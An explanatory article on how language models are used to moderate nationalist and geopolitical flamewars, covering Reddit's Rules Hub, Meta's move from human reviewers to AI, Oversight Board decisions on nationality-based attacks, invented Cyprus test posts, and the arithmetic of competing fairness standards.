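# Language Models as Moderators of Nationalist and Geopolitical Flamewars

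## How language models came to moderate arguments between nations

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a website. For most of the history of social media, people did the hard part, with help from fairly simple software. In 2026 two of the largest platform companies, Reddit and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), began moving much more of the job to large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to read and write from enormous amounts of text.

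Some of the posts those models judge come from national flamewars, which are long, hostile public arguments online between people who side with rival countries. A holiday photo of Famagusta, a town in northern Cyprus, can start one. A Greek user writes that Turkey stole the town in the invasion of 1974. A Turkish user answers that it was not an invasion but a peace operation that saved Turkish Cypriots from massacre. Each is arguing from a national narrative, an account of the conflict that one side takes for granted, down to the names of places and events. Forty comments later, the Greek user is calling Turks a nation of thieves and the Turkish user is calling Greeks a nation of liars. These insults are nearly equivalent, which raises the question of whether a language model given one rule will treat them alike.

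Most such quarrels end when people get bored, but hostility between groups has spread offline often enough that platforms cannot ignore it. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay from APC, a network of civil society groups, describes the anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, which reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes after weeks of incitement on Facebook. A consultancy that Meta later hired found that the company had two people to review posts in Sinhala. The conflict was communal, not international, and it predates current models, so it is not evidence of how well they perform. It does explain part of their appeal, because a platform that cannot hire enough Sinhala readers might be able to use a model that reads Sinhala.

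Who moderates depends on the site. Under Reddit's content policy, volunteer moderators enforce the rules of each community (a "subreddit"), while paid staff, called admins, enforce rules for the whole platform. A community about one country tends to have moderators from that country, which matters when users from neighbouring countries join to argue. Meta has relied more on paid labour. For years it has combined software that detects spam and abuse with human moderators from contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

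### One post, from report to appeal

Take the comment about a nation of thieves. It comes to the platform's attention in one of two ways. Either a user reports it, or software scans it automatically as it goes up. (Reports are open to abuse, since a group of users can agree to report the same post all at once, which is known as mass reporting.)

The platform then passes the comment to a moderator model, a language model that reads a user's post and decides whether it breaks a rule. The platform also sends a policy prompt, which is the written rule the model has to apply. The rule might forbid insulting people for their nationality but allow criticism of governments and armies. The prompt might also contain definitions and exceptions, and the platform may include the comments that came before. The model returns a verdict of violation or no violation.

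People decide separately, and in advance, what happens next. On Reddit, the new system can send the post to a queue for a human moderator, filter it, or remove it outright. Reddit's moderators already use "filter" to mean hiding a post until one of them approves it. The author may also face penalties. In a 2024 report to California's attorney general, Reddit said that penalties for many violations of its sitewide rules start with a warning, increase to suspensions of three and then seven days, and end in a permanent ban.

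The process can remove a post that broke no rule (a wrongful removal) or leave up one that did (a missed violation). On paper, the author of a wrongly removed post can usually appeal. But Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often cannot appeal at all, or find the procedure opaque or impractical. A user on the other side of the argument who reported an insult and saw it stay up has also lost something, and a system built around removed posts can easily overlook that.

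### From word lists to written rules

The oldest automatic moderators look for words. Reddit's Automod removes or flags posts that match words, phrases or patterns listed by volunteer moderators. It is fast and predictable, and a moderator can see exactly why it acted on a post. But a filter that catches "nation of thieves" also catches the Turkish user who writes "he just called us a nation of thieves", and it misses the same insult in politer words. MIT Technology Review (2019) described research by Shagun Jhaver, a doctoral student and volunteer moderator who, with three colleagues, moderated several subreddits and interviewed 16 other moderators. They found that Automod saved work but that people still had to correct its mistakes.

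Toxicity scores were the next step, and the best-known came from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to measure toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make people leave a discussion". The website picks a threshold, say 0.8, and hides or queues any comment that scores higher. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 research papers that used or studied the service, reports that at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, for publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

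Several of the flaws they describe would matter especially in national arguments. Perspective scores a text on its own, so a sentence gets the same score whether a Greek aims it at a Turk or a Turk quotes it in complaint. It also tends to miss hatred that depends on background knowledge, such as "we should finish what we started in 1974", which contains no rude words. Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, which fits flamewars badly because insults keep people in the thread. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter.

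The model's scores were also unstable. Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers, and when researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. A website that kept the same threshold would in effect have changed its policy without anyone there deciding to.

A moderator model with a policy prompt differs from both of these because its rule is written in ordinary sentences that people can read. If the volunteers decide that quoting an insult is fine, they can add a line to the rule without retraining the model. But the rule needs interpreting. It can't cover every case, so the model decides what the rule leaves open as it makes each verdict, and it may well treat two nations' insults differently.

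*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how much a written rule controls a model's moderation decisions. It used 300 social media posts containing slurs, some hostile and some "reclaimed", meaning used with pride or affection by the group the slur targets. The study compared four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. None agreed reliably with annotators (people who label posts) from the communities concerned. Adding definitions to the prompt could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their stated reasons more than their verdicts. Slurs differ from national insults, and the general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, are old as of late 2026, so the error rates do not carry over to newer models judging national insults. Still, the steering result gives platforms that rewrite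 their rules a reason to check whether any verdicts have changed.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, offers no help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort. Websites that depended on Perspective have to pick a replacement, and many will presumably pick a language model. They will then have a rule they can edit, but no longer a standard, however flawed, that thousands of others also use. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, but after the shutdown researchers won't be able to run new tests on it, such as swapping the two nations in a comment to see whether the score changes.

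### Reddit's Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced the wider release of Rules Hub, its own replacement for word lists. The tool uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a community's rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested it in the preceding months. Newly created communities got it first, and a broader rollout was due later in the year.

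The volunteers keep much of the control. They write the rules, and Social Media Today quotes Reddit as saying that they also choose which rules the system enforces automatically and what happens when a post triggers one. They can let the model delete posts with no human involved. They can also try a rule on old posts before switching it on, and later read logs of why the system acted. The trial run may be the most useful feature for a community plagued by flamewars, since moderators could test a rule on last month's fight and see whose comments it would have removed.

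Reddit had already been adding smaller tools of this kind. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in March Reddit introduced AI-suggested reasons for removals and extended a feature that warns people before they post something that breaks the rules.

Many moderators were unimpressed. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who called Automod "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. One moderator's count doesn't show how well the tool works elsewhere, but Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod. The plan is narrower than some complaints suggest. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) notes that Rules Hub and two companion tools will take over only Automod's enforcement functions, and that Reddit has promised to leave existing setups alone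 until moderators have helped test the replacements.

Reddit says Rules Hub is not ready for the site's larger or more complicated communities. Those probably include the big news and country forums where national arguments flare up, so the system may not have handled many serious flamewars yet. When it does, enforcing the intent of a rule could help or harm. A model that applies a rule as the moderators meant it will catch insults that no word list would. But if the moderators of a one-country community meant "no insults to our country", the model's enforcement will be lopsided because the rule is.

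### Meta's switch from reviewers to models

Meta's change is larger and less visible from outside the company. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps, wherever they consistently beat its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta had previously covered about 80 languages; the new systems would work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and would adapt to regional code words and slang.

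Some of the early results in that announcement are impressive. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams while making over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Others stopped scams, impersonators and account thieves. But none of the results concern hate speech or political argument. Spotting a fake shop and judging a quarrel over 1974 take different enough skills that success at the first is weak evidence about the second.

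By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, and the company was aiming for 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they may have learned any bias those decisions had towards one side of a national conflict. Meta had also told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so the model making the decisions may change without any change in the rules.

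Meta's case for its new moderation systems rests on two figures from its latest tests. The systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10 percent more actual violations, according to a company statement reproduced in Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The first figure is relative, so the models make 87 mistakes where human reviewers make 100. In the statement, Meta did not give the underlying error rate, break the results down by language or type of rule, or say who decided what counted as a mistake. The average could also improve while the remaining errors fell mostly on one side of a dispute.

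Employees gave the *Guardian* a much worse account in November. Dupré reports their complaints that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay, while the remaining staff work in "skeleton teams" and users struggle to get mistakes fixed. Months earlier, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported a similar complaint from an insider, that the models were still removing or quietly hiding harmless posts. Both accounts can be true, because a system can do better than tired contractors on average and still do badly on sarcasm in Urdu or other languages besides English, which is common in national flamewars.

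The outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). This suggests that takedowns are increasing but doesn't establish why, and some of the rise could come from more people knowing where to report them. The count also doesn't separate wrongful removals from deserved ones.

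Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes several cases from the autumn of 2026 in which Meta itself blamed its systems. In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts, and that its automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The electoral court told Meta to treat the two candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais a day. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors, but prosecutors argued that the errors differed from one candidate to the other. Bolsonaro's campaign said that it had been treated unfairly too. In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes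 during a national day of action. It first blamed unusually high activity, and the next day blamed a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

These cases are weaker evidence about moderator models than the headlines make them seem, because a mistranslation and a security alarm are not decisions about whether a post broke a rule. In the Brazilian case, though, a court asked Meta how its AI treats content about each side, which is almost exactly the question a national flamewar raises, and prosecutors found the answer incomplete.

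### Verdicts and refusals

Researchers use "content moderation" for both verdicts, which are decisions about a stranger's post, and refusals, in which a chatbot declines to answer its own user. Much of the evidence on how models treat nations concerns refusals. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write ten jokes about stupid Greeks. When the same model is given a rule and ten such jokes that other people have posted, its job is to sort them.

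A model's refusals to write insults or jokes may not predict its moderation verdicts. It might decline to write insults about either nation but still allow one nation's insults when strangers post them. Or it might refuse to write jokes about Greeks, agree to write them about Turks, and still apply a clear written rule equally to both. Uneven refusals are a reason to test the model's verdicts, but they can't replace that test.

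WildGuard, one of the systems Chance and Chang audited, was designed mainly for conversations between people and chatbots. It answers three yes-or-no questions: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. To use it on social media posts, Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful request" answer as a judgment that the post was derogatory. The workaround is reasonable, but whether a request is harmful is a different question from the one a platform needs to answer about a post.

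A moderator model can also refuse to process an offensive post. The platform then has no verdict, and the post stays up or waits for human review, depending on the default. If a model refused more often on insults against one nation than on insults against the other, enforcement would be unequal even if every verdict it gave was correct.

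## What breaks a rule in an argument between nations

A rule against insulting people for their nationality still allows users to insult their country. In the argument over Famagusta, the Greek user can write that Turkey is an occupying power run by crooks without breaking the rule. If the same user writes that Turks are crooks, the moderator should remove the post. Much of a moderator model's work in a flamewar is telling attacks on a country from attacks on its people, a distinction angry people rarely think about when they write.

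### States and people

A hostile post can target a state, its government, its army, its citizens or an ethnic group, and the same word can refer to more than one of these. "Turks" can mean the citizens of Turkey, millions of whom are Kurds, or ethnic Turks, including Cypriots who have never lived in Turkey. "Turkey" can mean the state, its current government or everyone who lives there.

*Hateful conduct*, Meta's current policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of characteristics such as ethnicity and national origin. States, governments and armies are institutions, so users can say nearly anything about them, but they can't attack citizens or ethnic groups for their national origin or ethnicity. Soldiers fall in between, because the policy gives "some protections" to an occupation when a post mentions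 it together with a nationality.

Meta has had trouble with the distinction. The Oversight Board's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024) covers three posts that Meta had removed and then referred to the Board as hard cases. The first, in Arabic, called both Russians and Americans criminals, but said the Americans were more honourable because they admit their crimes. The second, in a thread about Gaza, called all Israelis criminals. The third, by a user writing "as a Pakistani", called all Indians rapists. The Board restored the first post because a comparison of two great powers was most plausibly about their governments. It upheld the other two removals, although a minority thought Meta should have shown why a milder measure, such as limiting shares, wouldn't be enough.

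The Board then looked for signals that reviewers could apply to millions of posts. An accusation against soldiers, police or officials probably concerns the state, and so does an accusation of atrocities, which private citizens seldom commit. The word "all" suggests that the target is the people. The Board also proposed "the" as a clue but interpreted it inconsistently. In its summary, it says "the Americans" suggests a generalisation about everyone, but in the full decision it says the phrase may refer to a particular group. The clue would be even less reliable in Cyprus, because Greek normally puts an article before a nationality even in a sweeping generalisation, and Turkish has no definite article. A model that relied on it would interpret Greek and Turkish posts differently.

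The Board recommended an exception for accusations implicitly aimed at a state. In its reply, *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), Meta agreed that people sometimes name a nation when they mean its government, but promised only to assess whether an exception was feasible. The current policy doesn't contain one. Meta had told the Board that treating all protected groups equally makes the rule easier for reviewers to apply and for software to learn. It had also suggested leaving the distinction to in-house specialists, but the Board rejected this because posts reach them mainly through partner organisations, press coverage or concerned staff. In a flamewar, that would favour the side with better contacts.

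### Eight posts about one island

The following posts are invented, and most of them have an obvious counterpart from the other side.

A post that says "Turkey has been a thief since 1974" should stay up, because the date refers to something the state did. "Turkey is full of thieves" calls the people thieves and should come down. Both posts name Turkey, so a model can't tell them apart by checking whether a post contains "Turkey" or "Turks".

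The nearest real case to a post saying "Turkish soldiers are rapists" is the Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022). A user in Latvia had posted a photo of a body in Bucha, Ukraine, written that the Russian army "became fascist", and quoted a Soviet war poem containing the words "Kill him!" Two reviewers in turn judged this to be hate speech. Meta later reversed them, arguing that the army is an institution even though soldiers are people. The Board agreed that the post should stay up but found this argument unconvincing, because the user had written "army" and "soldiers" interchangeably. Its own reasons were that the post described particular acts in a particular war and attacked the soldiers as combatants, not as Russians. By that reasoning, "Turkish soldiers raped women in our village in 1974" can stay up, but the generalisation may have to be removed.

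OPORA, a Ukrainian civil society group, explained the decision partly by saying that the soldiers had really committed the crimes, but the Board didn't have to establish that. Under Meta's policy, groups lose protection from the most severe attacks if they are "described as" having carried out violent or sexual crimes, and users on either side can supply that description.

"I hope somebody wipes out the Greek army" is about an institution, but wiping out an army generally means killing the people in it, and Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy protects everyone from threats of death. The writer may only be hoping for a defeat, though. The Board also pointed out in the Russian case that the laws of war let armies target enemy combatants, so calls for that kind of violence need separate treatment.

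A user might write about a massacre in a Cypriot village, "Nobody was massacred in that village. The graves are props." This post names no nationality and contains no insult, but it would probably hurt more than "nation of liars". Meta lists Holocaust denial among its banned stereotypes and separately bans mocking the victims of hate crimes. The list of stereotypes begins with "such as", which leaves room for other examples, so the model has to decide whether denying this massacre belongs on it. It also has to decide whether "props" counts as mockery.

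A Greek Cypriot might caption a photo of Famagusta "Sunset over occupied Ammochostos", using the city's Greek name, and a Turkish Cypriot might caption the same photo "Sunset over Gazimağusa". Either caption can start a fight, but both should stay up because neither attacks anybody. A model might wrongly treat "occupied", or the less familiar of the two names, as a sign of hostility.

Names for people cause more trouble than names for places. Meta removed a Korean poem because it contained "wae-nom", a term for the Japanese that the company first took for a curse. According to the Oversight Board's *Political Korean Poem* (2024), after the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the word described Japanese soldiers as invaders and restored the poem.

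Greek and Turkish nationalists could both write, "There is no such thing as a Cypriot." Meta used to ban statements that a protected group doesn't exist, but dropped that rule when it renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct". The post now probably stays up, unless the model judges that it breaks another rule.

Whether the post "Settlers, go back to Anatolia" breaks Meta's rules depends on how the model classifies the many people who moved from Turkey to northern Cyprus after 1974. If "settlers" means Turks, the post calls for excluding people by national origin, which Meta bans. If it means immigrants, the post may be allowed, because Meta protects immigrants only from its most severe category of attack, and calls for exclusion fall into the milder one. How to classify these people is part of what the two sides are arguing about.

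A Greek Cypriot who writes "The whole island will be free" might mean reunification, but a Turkish Cypriot might read it as a plan for expulsion. A model can't tell which is meant from the sentence alone. It might be able to tell from the rest of the post, or from the author's other posts if the platform shows them to the model.

### Rules that are uneven as written

A model that applied every rule exactly as written could still treat one side more harshly. Under the earlier version of Meta's policy, calling a nationality thieves fell into the more severe of two tiers and calling it liars into the less severe one, so the two insults from the Famagusta thread would have counted as offences of different gravity. Presumably nobody drafted that version with Cyprus in mind, but it was uneven there because each side happened to favour a different insult. Meta now puts dishonesty and "basic criminality"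 in the same tier.

Other rules affect the sides differently depending on whether they have a state. Meta bans people from admitting to serious violence but makes an exception for violence by police, the military or state security. A soldier can therefore post about taking part in a raid, while an insurgent who did the same would break the rule. Meta also bans glorifying groups on its list of dangerous organisations. When one side fights through a regular army and the other through a listed group, only the listed group's supporters are likely to break that rule. The Intercept (2023) reported that an audit commissioned by Meta found that the company's rules violated Palestinians' human rights by stifling political speech, and that the audit singled out this policy.

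The list can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a group that massacres civilians belongs on it. In that case, the way to fix a double standard is to list more groups. But enforcing the list consistently won't settle the dispute over who belongs on it. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, Kate Klonick, a law professor, made the general point to The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines "was always a political enterprise" and that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones.

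### The exception for Russian invaders

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta temporarily changed its hate speech policy in an openly one-sided way. Reuters reported the change after seeing internal emails, in a story carried by TechCentral. Meta confirmed that it was allowing speech such as "death to the Russian invaders", which it would normally remove, but not credible calls for violence against Russian civilians. According to the emails, Meta also allowed some calls for the deaths of Vladimir Putin and his Belarusian ally Alexander Lukashenko. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta would still remove those calls if they contained two signs of being credible threats.

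Meta narrowed the permission within days. On the Friday, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended it as protecting speech "as an expression of self-defense" and said that Meta had "no quarrel with the Russian people", according to ABC 17 News' *Meta says it doesn’t allow calls for assassinating heads of state*. Russia opened a criminal case against the company the same day. Al Arabiya's *Meta narrows guidance to restrict calls for assassination* (2022) reports that by Sunday Clegg was telling staff that the guidance never condoned violence against Russians in general, and that calls to assassinate a head of state remained banned. The exception now covered only users in Ukraine, and only speech about the invasion.

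People outside Meta also struggled to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the original Reuters headline referred to calls for violence against "Russians", which the agency later changed to "invading Russians".

One argument for the exception is that the ordinary rule was already lopsided. Only people whose country is invaded have invaders to curse, so a ban on "death to the invaders" silenced Ukrainians but did not affect Russians. The exception also has some support in law. In the Russian poem decision, the Oversight Board noted that the UN Charter permits self-defence against aggression, and urged Meta to take unlawful invasions into account in its policies. It added that people who have stopped fighting, such as prisoners of war, are not lawful targets.

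But an exception for one war gives people in every other war reason to ask why they don't get one. Limiting the exception to users in Ukraine was also odd, since a refugee in Warsaw could lose a post that a cousin in Kyiv could keep. And it is easy to confuse the invaders with Russians in general, as the headline showed, so a tired reviewer or an error-prone model may let through hatred of civilians.

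The hardest problem is deciding who counts as an invader. For Ukraine, the Board could cite a UN General Assembly vote. In the Famagusta thread, one user writes "invasion" and the other "peace operation", so a model with an exception for victims of invasion would have to accept one side's account of the war before it could judge the posts. Meta could write an exception for victims of any invasion the Assembly has condemned. That would apply one test to every country, but it would leave the decision to a political body and exclude wars the Assembly never voted on.

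### A slogan with two readings

"From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which today contains Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) covers three Facebook posts from November 2023 that used the phrase. One was a comment with hashtags and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another showed watermelon slices spelling out the slogan. It had about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it. The third was a Canadian group's statement of solidarity with Palestinians. Meta left all three up, and the Board unanimously agreed that they broke no rule.

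The Board split over what to do with less clear posts. The majority held that the phrase has no single meaning. Some people use it to call for the destruction of Israel and the removal of its Jews, and others to call for equal rights, a Palestinian state or a ceasefire. The majority therefore opposed a ban, a presumption in favour of removal, and even using the phrase to trigger review. Meta likewise removes a post containing the slogan only if something else in the post breaks a rule.

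A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly signals otherwise. Hamas put the phrase in its 2017 charter, and these members thought its attack of 7 October 2023 had changed what an ambiguous use conveys. Their approach responds to the fear that many Jewish readers feel on seeing the words, but it would require only one side to explain itself. Likud, an Israeli party, declared in its 1977 platform that between the sea and the Jordan "there will only be Israeli sovereignty", and a presumption based on Hamas's place on Meta's list would not apply to that phrase. Defenders of the presumption could reply that Likud is not a terrorist organisation, but the dispute would then again be about the list.

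Evidence about how people used the slogan was limited. Researchers working for the Board counted 82,082 English uses on Facebook in roughly the six months after the attack, compared with 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts that combined it with explicit calls to kill Jews, but their data excluded anything Meta had already removed, so they couldn't tell how common such posts had been.

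The majority's rule is easier for a moderator model to follow. A platform can use a policy prompt to instruct the model to disregard the slogan and judge the rest of the post. Under the minority's rule, the model would have to recognise every way a person might signal that they don't support Hamas, even in a six-word post.

### What India and Pakistan fight over on Reddit

Invented posts and appeal cases show where a rule is hard to apply, but not what people in a long national dispute argue about. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) examines that question across six crises. Four were military: the Pulwama bombing and India's Balakot airstrike in February 2019, the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, and India's Operation Sindoor in May 2025. The other two were India's August 2019 revocation of Article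 370, which had given its part of Kashmir special status, and a ceasefire agreement in February 2021.

The researchers collected posts and their comments from ten Reddit communities between January 2019 and June 2025. Six focus on India, one (r/pakistan) focuses on Pakistan, and three, including r/worldnews, serve a general audience. After removing irrelevant threads, bots, deleted text and very short comments, the researchers had 305,217 comments.

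Software did most of the labelling. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled each comment's sentiment, its stance towards each country, and its frame, or how it explains the conflict. The frames were humanitarian (such as a comment about who died in an airstrike), security (such as a comment about deterrence), political, economic, religious or cultural, and historical grievance. Perspective scored toxicity, with 0.5 as the threshold, and a smaller model the researchers had trained classified toxic comments by whether they attacked a particular person or group.

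Human coders checked samples. Where two coders agreed on the frame labels, GPT-5.2's agreement with them was 0.775, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model agreed less with a coder who read Hindi and Urdu than with one who relied on translations, so it may have missed some local context.

The study measured disagreement using a flag that Reddit puts on comments with many upvotes and many downvotes. The share of flagged comments varied as follows.

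| Comments grouped by | Most contested | Least contested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | General-audience, 11.74% | India-aligned, 4.75% | 2.47 |
| Frame | Humanitarian, 10.45% | Economic, 5.89% | 1.77 |
| Toxicity | Toxic, 7.57% | Not toxic, 6.82% | 1.11 |

In r/pakistan the figure was 8.24 percent. Humanitarian comments in general-audience communities were the most divisive combination, at over 17 percent, and 87 percent of the contested ones had no toxicity label. The researchers read several hundred of them and repeatedly found disputes over facts, such as the ratio of troops to residents in Kashmir or the number of people in detention. One comment compared India's conduct in Kashmir with China's in Xinjiang. A rule like Meta's allows such accusations against states and armies.

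The study also followed 1,560 users who had commented at least three times both inside and outside their usual group of communities. The share of their comments opposing the other side rose from 34.2 percent inside the group to 38.0 percent outside it, while the share containing targeted toxicity fell from 8.8 to 7.9 percent. The fall in toxicity is less certain, because the model's labels for targets matched the human coders' labels only moderately well. The outside comments were also often in general-audience forums rather than the rival country's community.

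In the general-audience communities, votes on comments about security favored those opposing Pakistan. Among the highest-scoring quarter of these comments, 46.9 percent opposed Pakistan and 3.9 percent opposed India. In the lowest-scoring quarter, around 20 percent opposed each country. A platform that used downvotes to choose which comments to review could examine one side's arguments more closely than the other's.

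The study has several limitations. The researchers looked for more Pakistani communities, but none of the other 19 candidates had more than 11 matching posts, so r/pakistan alone represents the Pakistani side. Operation Sindoor accounted for 43 percent of the comments in the main analysis, although the ranking of the three groups of communities was the same without it. About 96 percent of the comments showed no sign of Hindi or Urdu. The flag for contested comments also misses those that nearly everyone rejected.

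Moderation had also changed the sample, because moderators or Reddit had removed the text of 72,148 comments before the researchers could read them. Removed and deleted text together made up 27.3 percent of comments in r/pakistan and 16.6 percent in the India-aligned communities. If the worst insults were among the missing comments, the weak link between toxicity and contested votes applies only to the comments that remained.

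Even so, the results are a problem for any platform that sends the most toxic comments to moderators first. Such a queue will catch crude abuse but put a polite, bitterly contested claim about dead civilians near the bottom. Khare and colleagues suggest a queue based on frame and community instead, but warn against using it to remove posts, since most of what it found would be legitimate argument. A moderation team could still use one to choose test cases for its model, such as polite accusations against an army. A model might mistake this criticism of a state for an attack on its people, and moderators would rarely see that mistake in a queue sorted by toxicity.

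## What it means to enforce a rule evenly

Suppose the argument over Famagusta runs for a month, and the moderators then publish how many comments they removed from each side. Greek and Turkish users each cite the figures as proof that the model is biased against them. Both sides may have done the arithmetic correctly, because "evenly" can mean several things, and a moderator can meet one standard while failing another on the same comments.

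### Four standards

Swap symmetry is the easiest to state. A moderator has it if the verdict stays the same when the two nations in a post trade places and nothing else changes. If "Turks are a nation of thieves" comes down, "Greeks are a nation of thieves" has to come down too. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, wrote a formal version for toxicity classifiers, which give each text a score between 0 and 1. Call the score of a text f(x) and the score of its swapped twin f(x′). The classifier passes if, for every pair,

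|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the tester will put up with. A moderator that returns only "violation" or "no violation" passes if the two verdicts match. One model they describe rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent, which fails for any sensible ε.

Enforcement is even in the sense of equal error rates if, across many real posts, the moderator wrongly removes the same percentage of harmless posts from Greek users as from Turkish users, and misses the same percentage of each group's rule-breaking posts. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, calls this error rate balance.

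Equal removal rates mean that the moderator removes the same percentage of each side's posts, whatever the posts contain. Statisticians call this statistical parity.

Whether a rule is neutral depends on the policy prompt, not the model. A rule is neutral between two national narratives if a moderator can apply it without accepting either side's account of the conflict. "Don't insult people for their nationality" meets this standard, but "Don't justify the invasion of 1974" doesn't, because "invasion" is the Greek side's word for what happened. BSR, a consultancy that audited Meta's handling of the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine, likewise distinguished bias in a policy from bias in the system that enforces it.

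The separation matters because errors can only be judged against a rule. Axios' *Facebook, Instagram loosen some hate speech restrictions amid Russian invasion* (2022) reports that Meta's temporary exception for curses on Russian invaders at first covered users in 12 countries, including Russia. A moderator that applied it perfectly would have left up a wish for the death of Russian soldiers and removed the same wish about Ukrainian soldiers. Its error rates would have been zero for both sides, and it would have failed swap symmetry only because the rule treated them differently.

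People often use a looser definition of even enforcement. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, describes fair moderation as one process and one set of criteria for everybody, with a chance to appeal. That is a sensible minimum, but it guarantees very little, because a platform could send every post to the same model with the same prompt and the model could still be much worse at interpreting Turkish than Greek.

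### A thousand comments from each side

In an invented case, sides A and B each post 1,000 comments. The moderator has the same error rates for both sides, catching 80 percent of violations and wrongly removing 5 percent of the other comments. The sides differ only in how many of their comments break the rule, 100 for A and 200 for B.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
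| Violations removed | 80 | 160 |
| Violations left up | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless comments removed | 45 | 40 |
| All removals | 125 | 200 |
| Share of removals that were wrongful | 36% | 20% |

B's users will point out that they lost 200 comments and A's users lost 125. A's users will answer that more than a third of the removals on their side were mistakes, compared with a fifth of B's. They can add that 40 of B's insults stayed up, but only 20 of their own did. All these figures are true, and the moderator was equally accurate with both sides.

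Wrongful removals make up a larger share of all removals for A because A has more harmless comments that the moderator can remove by mistake (900 against 800) and fewer real violations.

A platform that tried to settle one of these complaints would create another. To remove as many of A's comments as B's, 200 each, the moderator would have to take down 75 more of A's. Only 20 of A's violations are still up, so at least 55 of those 75 comments would be harmless, and half of A's removals would then be wrongful. The moderator could instead cut B's removals to 125 to match A's. Even if it first restored all 40 of B's wrongly removed comments, it would still have to restore 35 real insults.

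The platform could instead lower the wrongful share of A's removals from 36 percent to 20 percent. To do that while still catching 80 violations, the moderator would have to cut wrongful removals on A's side from 45 to 20. A harmless comment from A would then have a 2.2 percent chance of being removed, while one from B would still have a 5 percent chance, so B would have a new and much stronger complaint than before.

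### Why the figures can't all match

The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If a moderator has the same error rates for both sides, the gap between their removal rates is

(difference in violation rates) × (share of violations caught − share of harmless posts removed).

In the example, the gap in removal rates is 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points (12.5 versus 20 percent). The gap disappears only if both sides break the rule equally often, or if the moderator is useless because it removes harmless posts as readily as violations. Even a perfect moderator would remove 10 percent of A's comments and 20 percent of B's.

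Improving the model can make a platform look more biased to anyone who judges it by the gap in removal rates. Suppose a better moderator catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly removes only 1 percent of harmless comments. The wrongful share of removals falls to about 9 percent for A and 4 percent for B, so A has less to complain about. But the gap in removal rates grows from 7.5 to 9.4 points.

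Chouldechova proved the corresponding result for the 36 and 20 percent. Let p be the share of a side's comments that break the rule, and let precision be the share of its removals that were correct. Then

wrongful removal rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (share of violations caught).

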